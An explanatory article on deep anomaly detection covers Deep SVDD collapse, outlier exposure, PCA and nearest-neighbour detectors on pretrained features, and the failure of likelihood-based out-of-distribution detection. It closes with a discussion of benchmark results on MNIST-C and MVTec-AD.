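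Suppose a sensor's normal readings are 9, 10 and 11, the centre c is 1, and the network is a single unit with output wx + b. With w = 0 and b = 1, every reading gives an output of 1, exactly at the centre. If the designer removes the constant b, the best weight is about 0.099. The three normal readings then score at most 0.011, while a reading of 20 scores 0.97 and a reading of 0 scores 1. Deep SVDD therefore normally omits these constants, called bias terms, and its users fix c before training at a value that zero weights don't produce. They also avoid units with bounded outputs, which can saturate and act like a constant.

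These rules prevent total collapse but not partial collapse. If a second sensor always shows 5 during normal operation, a network that multiplies this value by 0.2 and ignores the first sensor has a loss of zero apart from the weight penalty. It would miss every fault in the first sensor. Ruff and colleagues warn of such "blind spots" in the input space. But the method is also meant to ignore some variation. For example, a detector of damaged nuts should ignore a nut's orientation. Normal data alone are not enough to distinguish harmless variation from variation that will matter.

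Researchers have proposed many remedies. *DASVDD* (2021) adds an autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss. A network that maps everything to one point cannot rebuild its inputs, so the total loss stays high and training can safely adjust the centre too. But the user has to balance the two losses, and a bad balance can leave the model minimising only one. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) injects noise and adds a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. This makes the restrictions on bias terms and units unnecessary, and an adaptive rule balances the losses. Other methods penalise features that vary too little, or freeze a network already trained for another task.

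*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first defect of the original method. The second is that the method sets its centre and radius by rules of thumb instead of learning them during training.

Autoencoders suffer less from collapse. If an encoder gives every input the same code, the decoder can at best return the mean of the data, which leaves a large error. Their typical danger is that the network copies everything. Flows have built-in protection against collapse, because the correction for stretching makes the loss rise without limit as the backward map squeezes the data together.

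### Examples of what is not normal

Examples of anomalies also prevent collapse, because a network trained to keep them away from the centre cannot map every input there. They add information about the anomaly distribution that normal data cannot supply. Ruff and colleagues distinguish artificial, auxiliary and true negative examples, in increasing order of usefulness.

An analyst can draw artificial examples uniformly from the data space and train a classifier to tell them from the normal data. With enough examples, the classifier estimates a density level set, the region where the density of normal data exceeds a constant. This works badly when the data have many features. In ten dimensions, a ball that touches every side of a cube fills 0.25% of it, and in 20 dimensions it fills about 0.0000025%. If the normal data occupy such a ball, hardly any uniform points land near it, so the classifier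 gets little information about where its edge should be. For pictures, uniform points are images made of random pixels, which almost any rule can tell from a photograph.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training with large collections of auxiliary examples, which are real data from outside the normal set, such as photographs from the web. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the total loss for this method as the ordinary loss on normal data plus λ times a second loss on the auxiliary data. For a classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, the second loss is lowest when the classifier gives each class a probability of 50% on the auxiliary pictures. A low top probability then suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the method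 significantly improved detection for both text and images, including detection of anomalies unlike those used in training.

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that Outlier Exposure had the best results at the time on two standard tests built from the photo collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tests treat one class of picture as normal and the others as anomalies. Web photographs are a good guess at the anomaly distribution in these tests because the anomalies are also photographs of other things.

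The guess is much worse for images of industrial products. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) showed that an ordinary classifier, trained to separate normal pictures from auxiliary ones, can detect anomalies surprisingly well without a specialized method. But random natural images were not very informative on MVTec-AD, a collection of images of industrial products with real defects. A picture of a beach, for example, does not help a program find a scratch on a metal nut. The approach also works less well when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle.

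True anomalies, confirmed by an expert, are the most useful examples, and even a few can improve detection considerably. *Deep SAD*, a semi-supervised relative of Deep SVDD, incorporates them by changing only the loss. If s is the squared distance from the centre, the loss is s for a normal example and 1/s for an anomaly. A known fraud at a squared distance of 0.01 has a loss of 100, while one at 4 has a loss of 0.25, so training pushes the frauds outwards. In the general objective, both losses take the form s^y, with y = 1 for normal examples and y = −1 for anomalies. The method can still miss a new kind of fraud that the network maps near the centre.

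### The two moons

Ruff and colleagues compare the three groups on an artificial dataset with two features, which they call *Big Moon, Small Moon*. Normal data lie along two crescents of different sizes, with a little Gaussian noise. The 1,000 training observations have no labels, and the anomalies in the test can occur anywhere in the plotted area with equal probability. For each group there is one method on the raw data, one with a kernel and one with a neural network. The table gives their AUC:

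| Group | Raw data | Kernel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Gaussian, 74.3% | kernel density estimation, 81.8% | RealNVP, a normalizing flow, 96.3% |
| Boundary | smallest ellipsoid, 74.7% | SVDD, 90.9% | Deep SVDD, 97.5% |
| Reconstruction | PCA, 66.8% | kernel PCA, 94.0% | autoencoder, 97.9% |

On these data, the features matter more than the group a method belongs to. All three methods improve at each step from raw data to kernel to network, and the three networks are within 1.6 percentage points of each other. The accompanying plots show why raw data and kernels do worse than networks. A Gaussian or an ellipsoid has to cover the empty space between the moons, and PCA accepts every point along a line, however far away. Kernel density estimation can follow the moons' curves, but it uses bumps of the same width for both moons even though their scales differ.

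The best reason to use a toy dataset like this is that plots can show the region each method accepts, which is impossible for images with a million pixels. The plots also show that the flow joins the two moons with a bridge of density, which can't be seen from its AUC of 96.3%. The bridge appears because the flow's layers can only produce a connected shape.

The scores themselves deserve less trust. If kernel density estimation and SVDD both used a Gaussian kernel, they both score points with weighted sums of Gaussian functions, so the nine-point gap between them must come from the weights and the kernel width. A different width might shrink the gap. The anomalies are also spread evenly, which makes a density threshold the best possible test, and 1,000 observations are plenty for two features. The toy example cannot show whether a network learns useful features from pictures or detects a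 dog among cats. On real pictures, the ranking is much less orderly, and shallow methods sometimes do best.

### What the objective leaves out

Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not cover a large family of "distance-based" methods. These include nearest-neighbour detectors such as the local outlier factor, which have no training phase in which to minimise a loss.

*Isolation Forest* is another popular method that doesn't fit the objective. It picks a random feature, cuts the data at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats until every observation is alone. Anomalies tend to need few cuts. Of the eight bus journeys from the 2009 survey's methods, seven last between 9 and 12 minutes and one lasts 25. The first cut has a 13 in 16 chance of falling between 12 and 25, which isolates the slow journey. Each full set of cuts forms a tree,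 and the method averages the number of cuts an observation needs over many trees. It builds the trees from the data but doesn't choose the cuts to minimise a loss.

The basic nearest-neighbour rule can also be made to fit the formula, with some effort. Ruff and colleagues rewrite the negative logarithm of the kernel density estimate as a small network. Its first layer computes the squared distance from x to every training observation, multiplied by γ, and its second takes a soft minimum, a smooth average dominated by the smallest values. As γ grows and the bumps become narrower, the soft minimum approaches the true minimum, and the ranking approaches that given by the distance to the nearest neighbour. The rule can also be derived from the clustering method *k-means*, whose model in the review's table is the squared distance to the nearest of K centres. If K equals the number of training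 observations, each observation can be its own centre. The training loss is then zero, and the score is the squared distance to the nearest neighbour.

This construction depends as much on the flexibility of the objective as on nearest neighbours. Almost any training procedure that minimises something will fit, because the regularisation term may contain nearly anything. In the review's table it includes penalties such as νR², but also the number of clusters, the architecture of a flow and "adversarial training", in which two networks compete. Adversarial training cannot be added to an average loss as a term. The table is better understood as a catalogue of design decisions than as a theory that rules methods out.

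The shared model is useful as a catalogue. Researchers had already extended kernel SVDD to several spheres and to labelled anomalies, and the model makes it obvious how to extend Deep SVDD the same way. Gaps in the table also suggest new methods. For example, kernel PCA measures its error in feature space, while an autoencoder usually measures it in pixels. Ruff and colleagues asked whether an error in a network's feature space might work better, and pointed to early results suggesting it could.

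### Simple rules on pretrained features

Some of the strongest recent detectors for industrial pictures measure errors in the feature space of a network that others have trained on huge collections of general pictures. They freeze this network and apply a classical rule to its output. Since the features are fixed, they cannot collapse. Ruff and colleagues' 2021 deep one-class detector for MVTec-AD had already started from the features of a network trained to recognise objects.

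DINOv2, a widely used network of this kind, divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each with a long list of numbers. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives the nearest-neighbour rule that a detector called AnomalyDINO applies to these lists. It stores all the patches of a few normal pictures in a "memory bank", and the score of a new patch p is

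min over stored patches q of (1 − cosine similarity of p and q).

The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Scoring an item by its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is the basic nearest-neighbour technique from the 2009 survey with k = 1, applied to different features.

*SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) replaces the memory bank with ordinary PCA. The method takes one normal picture, adds 30 randomly rotated copies and collects about 71,000 patch descriptions of 1,536 numbers each. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance and scores each new patch by its reconstruction error. A picture's score is the average error of its worst 1% of patches. With a single normal picture per product, the method reached an AUC of 97.1% on MVTec-AD and 93.2% on VisA, a harder set of industrial pictures. The paper reports 96.6%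 and 87.4% for AnomalyDINO on the same two sets.

Their ablation also shows the danger of copying the input. When PCA keeps all directions, it rebuilds every patch, normal or anomalous, and the AUC on MVTec-AD drops from 98.1% to 45.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

The comparison with AnomalyDINO overstates PCA's advantage. The difference on MVTec-AD is smaller than the 0.9-point standard deviation between SubspaceAD's runs with different normal pictures. On VisA, part of the difference probably comes from the network. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) reports that AnomalyDINO uses a small version of DINOv2, while SubspaceAD uses the largest. When Pröll and Hegenbart gave PatchCore, another nearest-neighbour method, the same large network, it trailed PCA on VisA by only 1.6 points with one normal picture and 0.4 points with four.

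Pröll and Hegenbart then improved on the single PCA. Suppose brightness varies on the shiny solder pads of a circuit board but not on its chips. One PCA for the whole board must capture changes in brightness, so it also reconstructs an oddly bright chip. Their method sorts the patches into up to 128 clusters with k-means and fits a separate PCA to each. A new patch's score is its smallest reconstruction error over all clusters. With one normal picture, the AUC was 97.3% on MVTec-AD and 94.0% on VisA.

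Every method was tested on the same ten random selections of normal pictures, because the choice of pictures can matter as much as the choice of method. On VisA, the local version gained 2.8 points on circuit boards and 2.0 on pictures with several copies of an object, but lost 0.7 on pictures of single objects. Assigning patches to clusters at random produced only part of the gain. Measuring the distance to the nearest of 256 cluster centres, without PCA, scored about one point lower than a single PCA.

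SubspaceAD fits the general objective easily. Its formula is that of kernel PCA with a frozen network in place of the kernel, and it fills the gap that Ruff and colleagues had noticed. The local version fits less closely because it minimises two objectives in turn, the distances to the cluster centres and then the reconstruction errors. AnomalyDINO is a distance-based method, and such methods fall outside the objective, although Ruff and colleagues mentioned hybrids that apply them to pretrained features.

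These detectors are shallow by the review's definition, because their feature map is fixed, but they are also deep, because that map is a trained network of many layers. More importantly, the objective describes only the last and easiest part of the work. The method of Lendering and colleagues needs no training beyond one PCA per product. Training DINOv2 took far more computation, and it used other pictures and a loss unrelated to anomalies. The formula includes that training only through the symbol φ.

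The quality of that step largely determines the result. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) tested its detector with many pretrained networks, and nearly all gave an AUC above 98% for whole images. The AUC closely tracked how accurately a linear classifier could sort ImageNet photographs using each network's features (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). That accuracy is therefore a useful guide for choosing a network for anomaly detection, even though the ImageNet test contains no anomalies.

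Pretrained features still do not determine what is normal. Lendering and colleagues rotate their normal pictures because the angle of a bottle or a nut on the inspection table usually doesn't matter. They don't rotate transistors, because a wrong orientation can itself be the defect. They had to supply the information about which rotations are normal themselves, because neither DINOv2 nor the single normal picture contains it.

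## Does low probability mean anomalous?

The 2021 definition calls an observation anomalous if its density under P⁺ is low. But density depends on how people record the data, so choosing how to record it partly decides what counts as anomalous. This decision is easier to overlook than the one about whether a rotated transistor is normal.

### Euros or logarithms

Suppose a bank knows exactly how its customers' payments are distributed. The median is €50, and the natural logarithm of the amount follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The bank wants to flag the 5% of payments with the lowest probability density. If it calculates density in euros, it flags payments below €1.30 and above €259. If it uses the logarithm of the amount, as analysts often do with money, it flags payments below €7 and above €355. A €3 payment is therefore an anomaly only on the logarithmic scale, and a €300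 payment only on the euro scale.

The two scales differ because density is measured per unit. Converting density from one scale to the other requires the same correction for stretching that normalizing flows use. If an invertible function f turns x into f(x), the density at f(x) is p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) uses this formula to remove low-density regions. Here f is the variable's own cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of observations below x. Its derivative is the density, so the new density is p_X(x) / p_X(x), or 1, everywhere between 0 and 1. For a standard Gaussian, a reading of 0 becomes 0.5 and a reading of 3 becomes 0.9987. The density at 0 was 90 times the density at 3, and now the two are equal. The transformation is invertible, so it removes the low-density regions without losing any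 information. With several features, the same method transforms each feature in turn, using its cumulative distribution function conditional on the earlier features.

Other transformations can produce almost any ranking of the observations. Even knowing that the transformed data follow a particular distribution doesn't determine the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh show that when the data have two or more features, a rotation that acts only on a small area can swap a central point of a Gaussian with a remote one, while the data as a whole still follow the same Gaussian.

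They also give an example in ordinary colour values. In a picture, nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) A person would notice the white pixels. But the near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colours 1,000 times as large as that of the white pixels, so the two groups have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey.

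Le Lan and Dinh rely on the principle that, given unlimited data, a detector's classifications should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR rejected their paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. The journal *Entropy* published the paper in December 2021.

The reviewers' position is reasonable. A bank that thinks in proportions has a good reason to use logarithms, and the scale is then part of what it means by normal. In the 2021 definition, the choice of scale affects the level set, which is the region of smallest volume, because volume depends on the coordinates. It also affects what the definition's default assumption, that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, implies. On the euro scale, the assumption implies as many anomalies between €300 and €400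 as between €0 and €100. On the logarithmic scale, it implies as many between €30 and €300 as between €3 and €30.

The dependence disappears if the analyst states the anomaly distribution and uses the ratio p⁻(x) / p⁺(x), because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. For example, anomalies spread evenly between −10 and 10 have density 0.05. After the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function is applied to every reading, the normal readings have density 1 everywhere, while the density of the anomalies becomes 0.13 at the old reading of 0 and 11.3 at the old reading of 3. The best detector therefore still flags extreme readings. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios but point out that they require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

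Using probabilities of categories instead of densities still requires someone to choose the categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a collection of pictures with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, half show cats, and the breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%. A model of breeds then makes every dog look 100 times as anomalous as any cat, while a model of species treats them alike. The species model is better for someone who wants to find other animals, but the pictures alone don't determine which model to use.

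### A thousand zeros

Even with the features fixed, observations can be extremely rare where the density is highest. With 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features, the density is highest at the origin, where all the values are zero. It falls with the distance r from the origin as exp(−r²/2), but the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹. Their product is largest at r = √999, or about 31.6, and about 95% of observations lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the origin is roughly 10²¹⁷ times as high as at 31.6, but the region near the origin has so little volume that almost no observations fall there.

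With a false alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold flags everything more than 32.8 from the origin and accepts the rest, including the empty middle. The accepted region is still the smallest that holds 95% of the observations. The middle, a ball of radius 30.2, makes up only about one part in 10³⁵ of that region's volume, so if anomalies are equally likely everywhere, accepting it means missing almost none of them. But if the features are sensor readings and the likely fault is a power cut that sets them all to zero, the threshold misses that fault.

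Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether an observation's density is close to the usual one, instead of whether it is high. The *typical set* consists of observations whose value of −log p is close to its average, the entropy H. Their test has three steps:

1. Estimate H as the average of −log p over the training data.
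2. Compute the average of −log p for a batch of new observations, and its distance from H.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from normal data held back from training, compute their distances, and flag the new batch if its distance is larger than nearly all of these.

For a single observation from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the distance is ½ × |1,000 − r²|. It exceeds 44 for about 5% of normal observations and equals 500 at the origin, so the test easily detects the power cut. Larger batches make the test more sensitive because averaging reduces chance variation, but the result applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which observation is anomalous.

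The test can still miss very strange observations. If all 1,000 values are exactly 1, then r² is 1,000 and the distance is zero, the most typical result possible. Li and colleagues note that nothing obliges anyone to judge typicality by r. The average of the 1,000 values also hardly varies in normal data, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and it gives the opposite verdicts:

| Observation | Density threshold | Typicality by distance from the origin | Typicality by average value |
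|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | accepts | flags | accepts |
| 1,000 ones | accepts | accepts | flags |

(They write that a point at distance √d from the origin looks highly atypical by its average, where d is the number of features. This is true of the 1,000 ones, but most points at that distance have an average near zero.)

Zhang and colleagues questioned why the typical set should matter. Their example uses a long series of coin tosses with a 75% chance of heads. In 1,000 tosses, the typical set contains the sequences with about 750 heads but not the sequence of all heads. Yet all heads is the most probable single sequence, about 10¹¹⁹ times as probable as any particular sequence with 750 heads. Replacing one of the 750-head sequences in the typical set with all heads would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are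 therefore not enough to justify excluding all heads.

Most people would still rightly be suspicious of 1,000 heads, because a two-headed coin would explain them. No comparably plausible cause would produce one particular sequence of 750 heads and 250 tails. That suspicion again depends on an assumption about P⁻, namely what anomalies look like. Typicality also depends on the representation. After the transformation that makes the density 1 everywhere, −log p is zero for every observation, so the typicality test accepts them all.

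In the outlook of their review, Ruff and colleagues describe the difference between high density and high probability in many dimensions, and concede that it "questions the standard theoretical density (level set) problem formulation" for some settings. But they leave the definition at the start of the review unchanged.

### House numbers among photographs

Nalisnick and his co-authors had devised the typicality test to explain an awkward result of their own. Generative models learn to produce new data that resemble their training data, and many can also compute the density, or *likelihood*, of any input. One would expect that likelihood to be low for images unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs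 of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Then they showed the first copy house numbers from SVHN and the second handwritten digits from MNIST.

They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the picture's likelihood, divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | New pictures of the same kind | Foreign pictures |
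|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the foreign pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value amounts to about 3,300 bits per picture. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the difference was not due to a few odd pictures. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet photographs also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way as Glow. The effect occurred in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs.

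Nalisnick and colleagues built a flow in which the likelihood's correction for stretching was the same for every picture, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of pictures it was trained on. Differences in that correction, which had seemed at first to be the cause, therefore do not fully explain the result.

### Simple pictures or a faulty model

This happens partly because neighbouring pixels are easy to predict in a smooth picture, whatever it shows. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020) compared Glow models trained separately on four collections, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN. All of them ranked pictures by likelihood in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96 between every pair. A score that hardly depends on the training data reveals little about whether a picture belongs with that data. Models limited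 to small patches gave much the same ranking, so local detail accounts for most of the likelihood.

In their 2021 review, Ruff and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to a bias towards "low-level background statistics", which gives simpler pictures higher likelihoods. They add that reconstruction methods have a similar weakness. For example, an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits can rebuild an all-black picture well, even though the picture contains no digit.

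Information theory makes the role of simplicity precise. If pictures come from a distribution Q and p is the model's density, the average of −log₂ p is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ p),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the pictures and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how badly the model fits them. Caterini and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that the entropy term explains the failures. The numbers for Glow fit this. A copy trained on house numbers needed only 2.057 bits per value for new ones, so their entropy can be no higher than that. The model of photographs needed 2.389, so its divergence from the house numbers is at least 0.33 bits per value, or about 1,000 bits per picture. It fits house numbers badly, but their low entropy outweighs the poor fit. A detector that compared the two models' likelihoods would benefit from those 1,000 bits, but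 to build it, somebody must expect house numbers.

This leaves open whether the likelihoods are wrong. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not be the same. If so, images of house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution of photographs and still never appear, like the 1,000 zeros.

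Zhang and colleagues find this implausible and blame errors in the models. They argue that you would not expect to draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with infinitely many draws, so the true density of a house number should be zero. They admit that nobody can test this assumption. If the two distributions do overlap, perfect detection is impossible, and a wrong model can beat the right one. To show that a wrong model can win, they treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained another on 40,000 of its samples. The true density separated the samples from celebrity faces with an AUC of 96%, while the poorly fitted copy reached 98%.

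A model can generate convincing photographs and still be badly wrong about house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues show how small an error is enough. Suppose there are a million possible normal pictures, all equally likely, and 100 foreign ones with a true probability of zero. A model that wrongly assigns 0.01% of the total probability to the foreign pictures gives each of them slightly more than it gives each normal picture. The usual measure of fit, the average of −log p on normal pictures, rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, and the model generates a foreign picture once in 10,000 attempts, so neither that measure nor a look at some samples would reveal the problem.

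This could also explain the typicality test's successes. If a faulty model gives out-of-distribution pictures excessively high likelihoods, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whether or not typical sets are relevant.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two collections are truly separate, since even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every picture possible. Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of representation can give a positive density to an observation whose density is zero. Both statements are correct, because the first concerns a distribution with noise and the second a distribution without it. The practical evidence for model error is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a generative model, to give foreign pictures low likelihoods without worsening its likelihoods for normal pictures. Equally good models without the fault therefore exist, but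 ordinary training doesn't find them. The bias towards simple pictures is compatible with this explanation, because it helps explain which errors the models make.

### The wrong question

Ruff and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection is the same problem as anomaly detection, but their conclusion doesn't follow from their premise. They reason that if an observation could have come from either of two distributions, nobody can determine which one produced it, so the task "reduces to" finding observations outside the dense regions of P⁺. One can still estimate which source is more probable, though, and that depends on both densities.

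Li and colleagues build their 2025 critique on this difference. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign rises with p(x | foreign) / p(x), and p(x) alone can't determine that ratio. Suppose normal readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact normal distribution and flags low densities has an AUC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the normal data badly, but its density then falls steadily from left to right across the data, and the AUC rises to 92.1%. The worse model scores higher only because the foreign readings lie on the right, and its AUC would be 7.9% if their mean were −2.

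They found the same conflict in trained models. One experiment fitted a Gaussian to each class of ImageNet photographs, using features from a trained network. Detection of foreign classes improved steadily as they deliberately made the Gaussians fit worse. A diffusion transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, detected foreign nature photographs fairly well but failed badly on pictures of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately without having trained on them.

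Most of the critique concerns detectors built on classifiers. Some of these flag an input when the classifier is unsure of its class. Such a detector may flag an ordinary picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse because the picture fits two classes, and it may accept a striped texture that the classifier confidently mislabels. In tests across 14 image classifiers and three collections of foreign pictures, a common detector of this type accepted 66.5% of the foreign pictures with its threshold set to accept 95% of normal ones.

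Other detectors flag inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', because the network's training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

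Better features reduce the problem but don't remove it. To estimate how well any detector could do with given features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both normal and foreign pictures. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUC was more than five points short of perfect on a difficult test. They call this shortfall irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. The Mahalanobis distance did worse, largely because it also counted irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUC by more than ten points on average, but finding them required the foreign pictures. The best combinations for one foreign collection also made detection worse on others.

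Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right target, but it requires an assumption about the other distribution, and Zhang and colleagues had proved that no test works for every such distribution. The critique also affects two uses of a density threshold differently, which Li and colleagues separate: anomaly detection, which may look for rare members of the normal distribution, and the detection of foreign inputs. A low density is good evidence that a cat belongs to a rare breed, provided the model is accurate and someone has decided that breeds matter, but it is much weaker evidence that the animal isn't a cat.

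### Repairs in 2026

The usual starting point is still the expectation that foreign data have low density. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review from December 2025, states this expectation but warns that flows can assign foreign data high density when directions in which normal data vary little dominate the likelihood. These failures may also occur mainly with images. The title of a February 2026 paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), implies that they are rare in tabular data, which are data in rows and columns, such as a bank's payment records.

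Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changes the flow's inputs and leaves the flow itself alone. The method compares each input with a memory bank of normal examples and perturbs it more the less it resembles them. This raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs and so lowers their likelihood. The method works even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, so in that case the information must come from the comparison with the memory bank. The method therefore looks much like a nearest-neighbour detector that also passes its inputs through a flow.

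Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still use a flow, but not its likelihood. A flow turns each normal picture into a list of numbers that should look like independent draws from a Gaussian. They found that foreign pictures turn into lists that are highly unusual in ways the likelihood doesn't capture, so they test how well each list fits the Gaussian. The list of 1,000 ones shows why this can work. Its distance from the origin is typical of a Gaussian draw, but a histogram of its values is a single spike instead of a bell curve. The method needs no foreign examples, keeps the false alarm rate at a chosen level, and showed no bias towards simple pictures in their tests.

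The proof by Zhang and colleagues applies to this score too. For example, if a test used only the histogram, sorting the 1,000 numbers of a normal observation from lowest to highest would not change the observation's score, although independent draws would practically never come out in that order.

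## Which methods detect best, and can a benchmark tell?

Every anomaly score fails on some kind of anomaly, so a comparison of detectors depends on which anomalies the test includes. Researchers usually compare detectors on a *benchmark*, a public collection of data with known answers. People who build a benchmark for ordinary image recognition collect pictures and label them, but a benchmark for anomaly detection also needs anomalies, and some of the important ones may never have occurred.

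### Three ways to obtain anomalies

The easiest way to build a benchmark is to take a dataset made for classification and treat some of its classes as anomalous. With the CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, aeroplanes can be normal and the other nine classes anomalous. This defines an anomaly in advance as a different kind of object. Ruff and colleagues warn that such anomalies may represent real ones poorly, and that the test may not include low-level faults such as noise.

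Another way to build a benchmark is to corrupt normal data. MNIST-C applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, stripes and rotation, to the handwritten digits of MNIST. The builder controls the anomalies and can make as many as needed, which allows precise estimates of error. But the builder has to guess what real anomalies look like. For example, a rotated digit counts as an anomaly in MNIST-C, although a post office would want to read it like any other digit.

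Ruff and colleagues think the ideal is to collect real cases and have an expert label them. In MVTec-AD, a set of pictures of 15 industrial products and materials, the labels even mark the defective pixels. Someone still has to choose which defects to include and how many. *One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the test set has 467 normal pictures and 1,258 anomalous ones, so 73% of it is anomalous. In real mass production the share can easily be below 1%, according to *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026). Labelled examples of fraud also become outdated as thieves adapt.

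### Nine detectors on digits and products

Ruff and colleagues tested nine methods on MNIST-C and MVTec-AD. Six are shallow, and the other three are an autoencoder, a deep one-class method and a generative adversarial network, in which two networks compete during training. For MNIST-C, each method learned from ordinary digits, and the AUC measured how well its scores separated corrupted digits from clean ones, one corruption at a time. For MVTec-AD, each method learned a separate model for every product. The table gives the AUC in percent for three of the corruptions, and the averages over all 15 corruptions and all 15 products:

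| Method | Brightness | Motion blur | Scale | MNIST-C average | MVTec-AD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100.0 | 38.1 | 7.5 | 80.6 | 62.3 |
| Smallest ellipsoid | 99.0 | 43.4 | 20.7 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| PCA | 100.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| Kernel density estimation | 100.0 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 57.5 | 63.6 |
| SVDD | 100.0 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 74.0 | 68.7 |
| Kernel PCA | 100.0 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 72.1 | 73.8 |
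| Adversarial network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 95.9 | 77.5 |
| Deep one-class method | 13.7 | 70.7 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 87.9 |
| Autoencoder | 100.0 | 95.1 | 40.4 | 89.9 | 63.1 |

Several of these numbers are far below the 50% that guessing would give. The Gaussian's 7.5% for changed scale means that a rescaled digit gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one in only 7.5% of pairs. The scores separate the two groups, but in the wrong order. Reversing them would raise this AUC to 92.5% but lower the AUC for changed brightness from 100% to 0%. Without labelled anomalies, nobody would know whether to reverse the scores.

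The likely cause is the bias towards simple pictures. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which brings a digit closer to the average of all digits. Shrinking a digit leaves more of the picture plain black. Both changes can give a picture a more normal score from a detector that measures the distance from typical pixel values.

The deep one-class method has the opposite strengths. It did best of the nine methods on changed scale, but its AUC on brightened digits was 13.7%, which means that it scored most of them as more normal than clean digits. For MNIST-C, its features came from a network trained to recognise letters, and brightness hardly matters for telling letters apart. This could explain an AUC near 50%, but not one so far below it.

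The ranking also changes between the two benchmarks. The deep one-class method is seventh on MNIST-C but first on MVTec-AD, where it has the highest AUC for nine of the 15 products. The autoencoder drops from second to eighth. The differences are even larger for single products. On pictures of screws, SVDD scored 8.6% and the adversarial network 99.6%. Plain PCA was best for pills and tied with kernel PCA for first place on toothbrushes. Ruff and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection has no "silver bullet".

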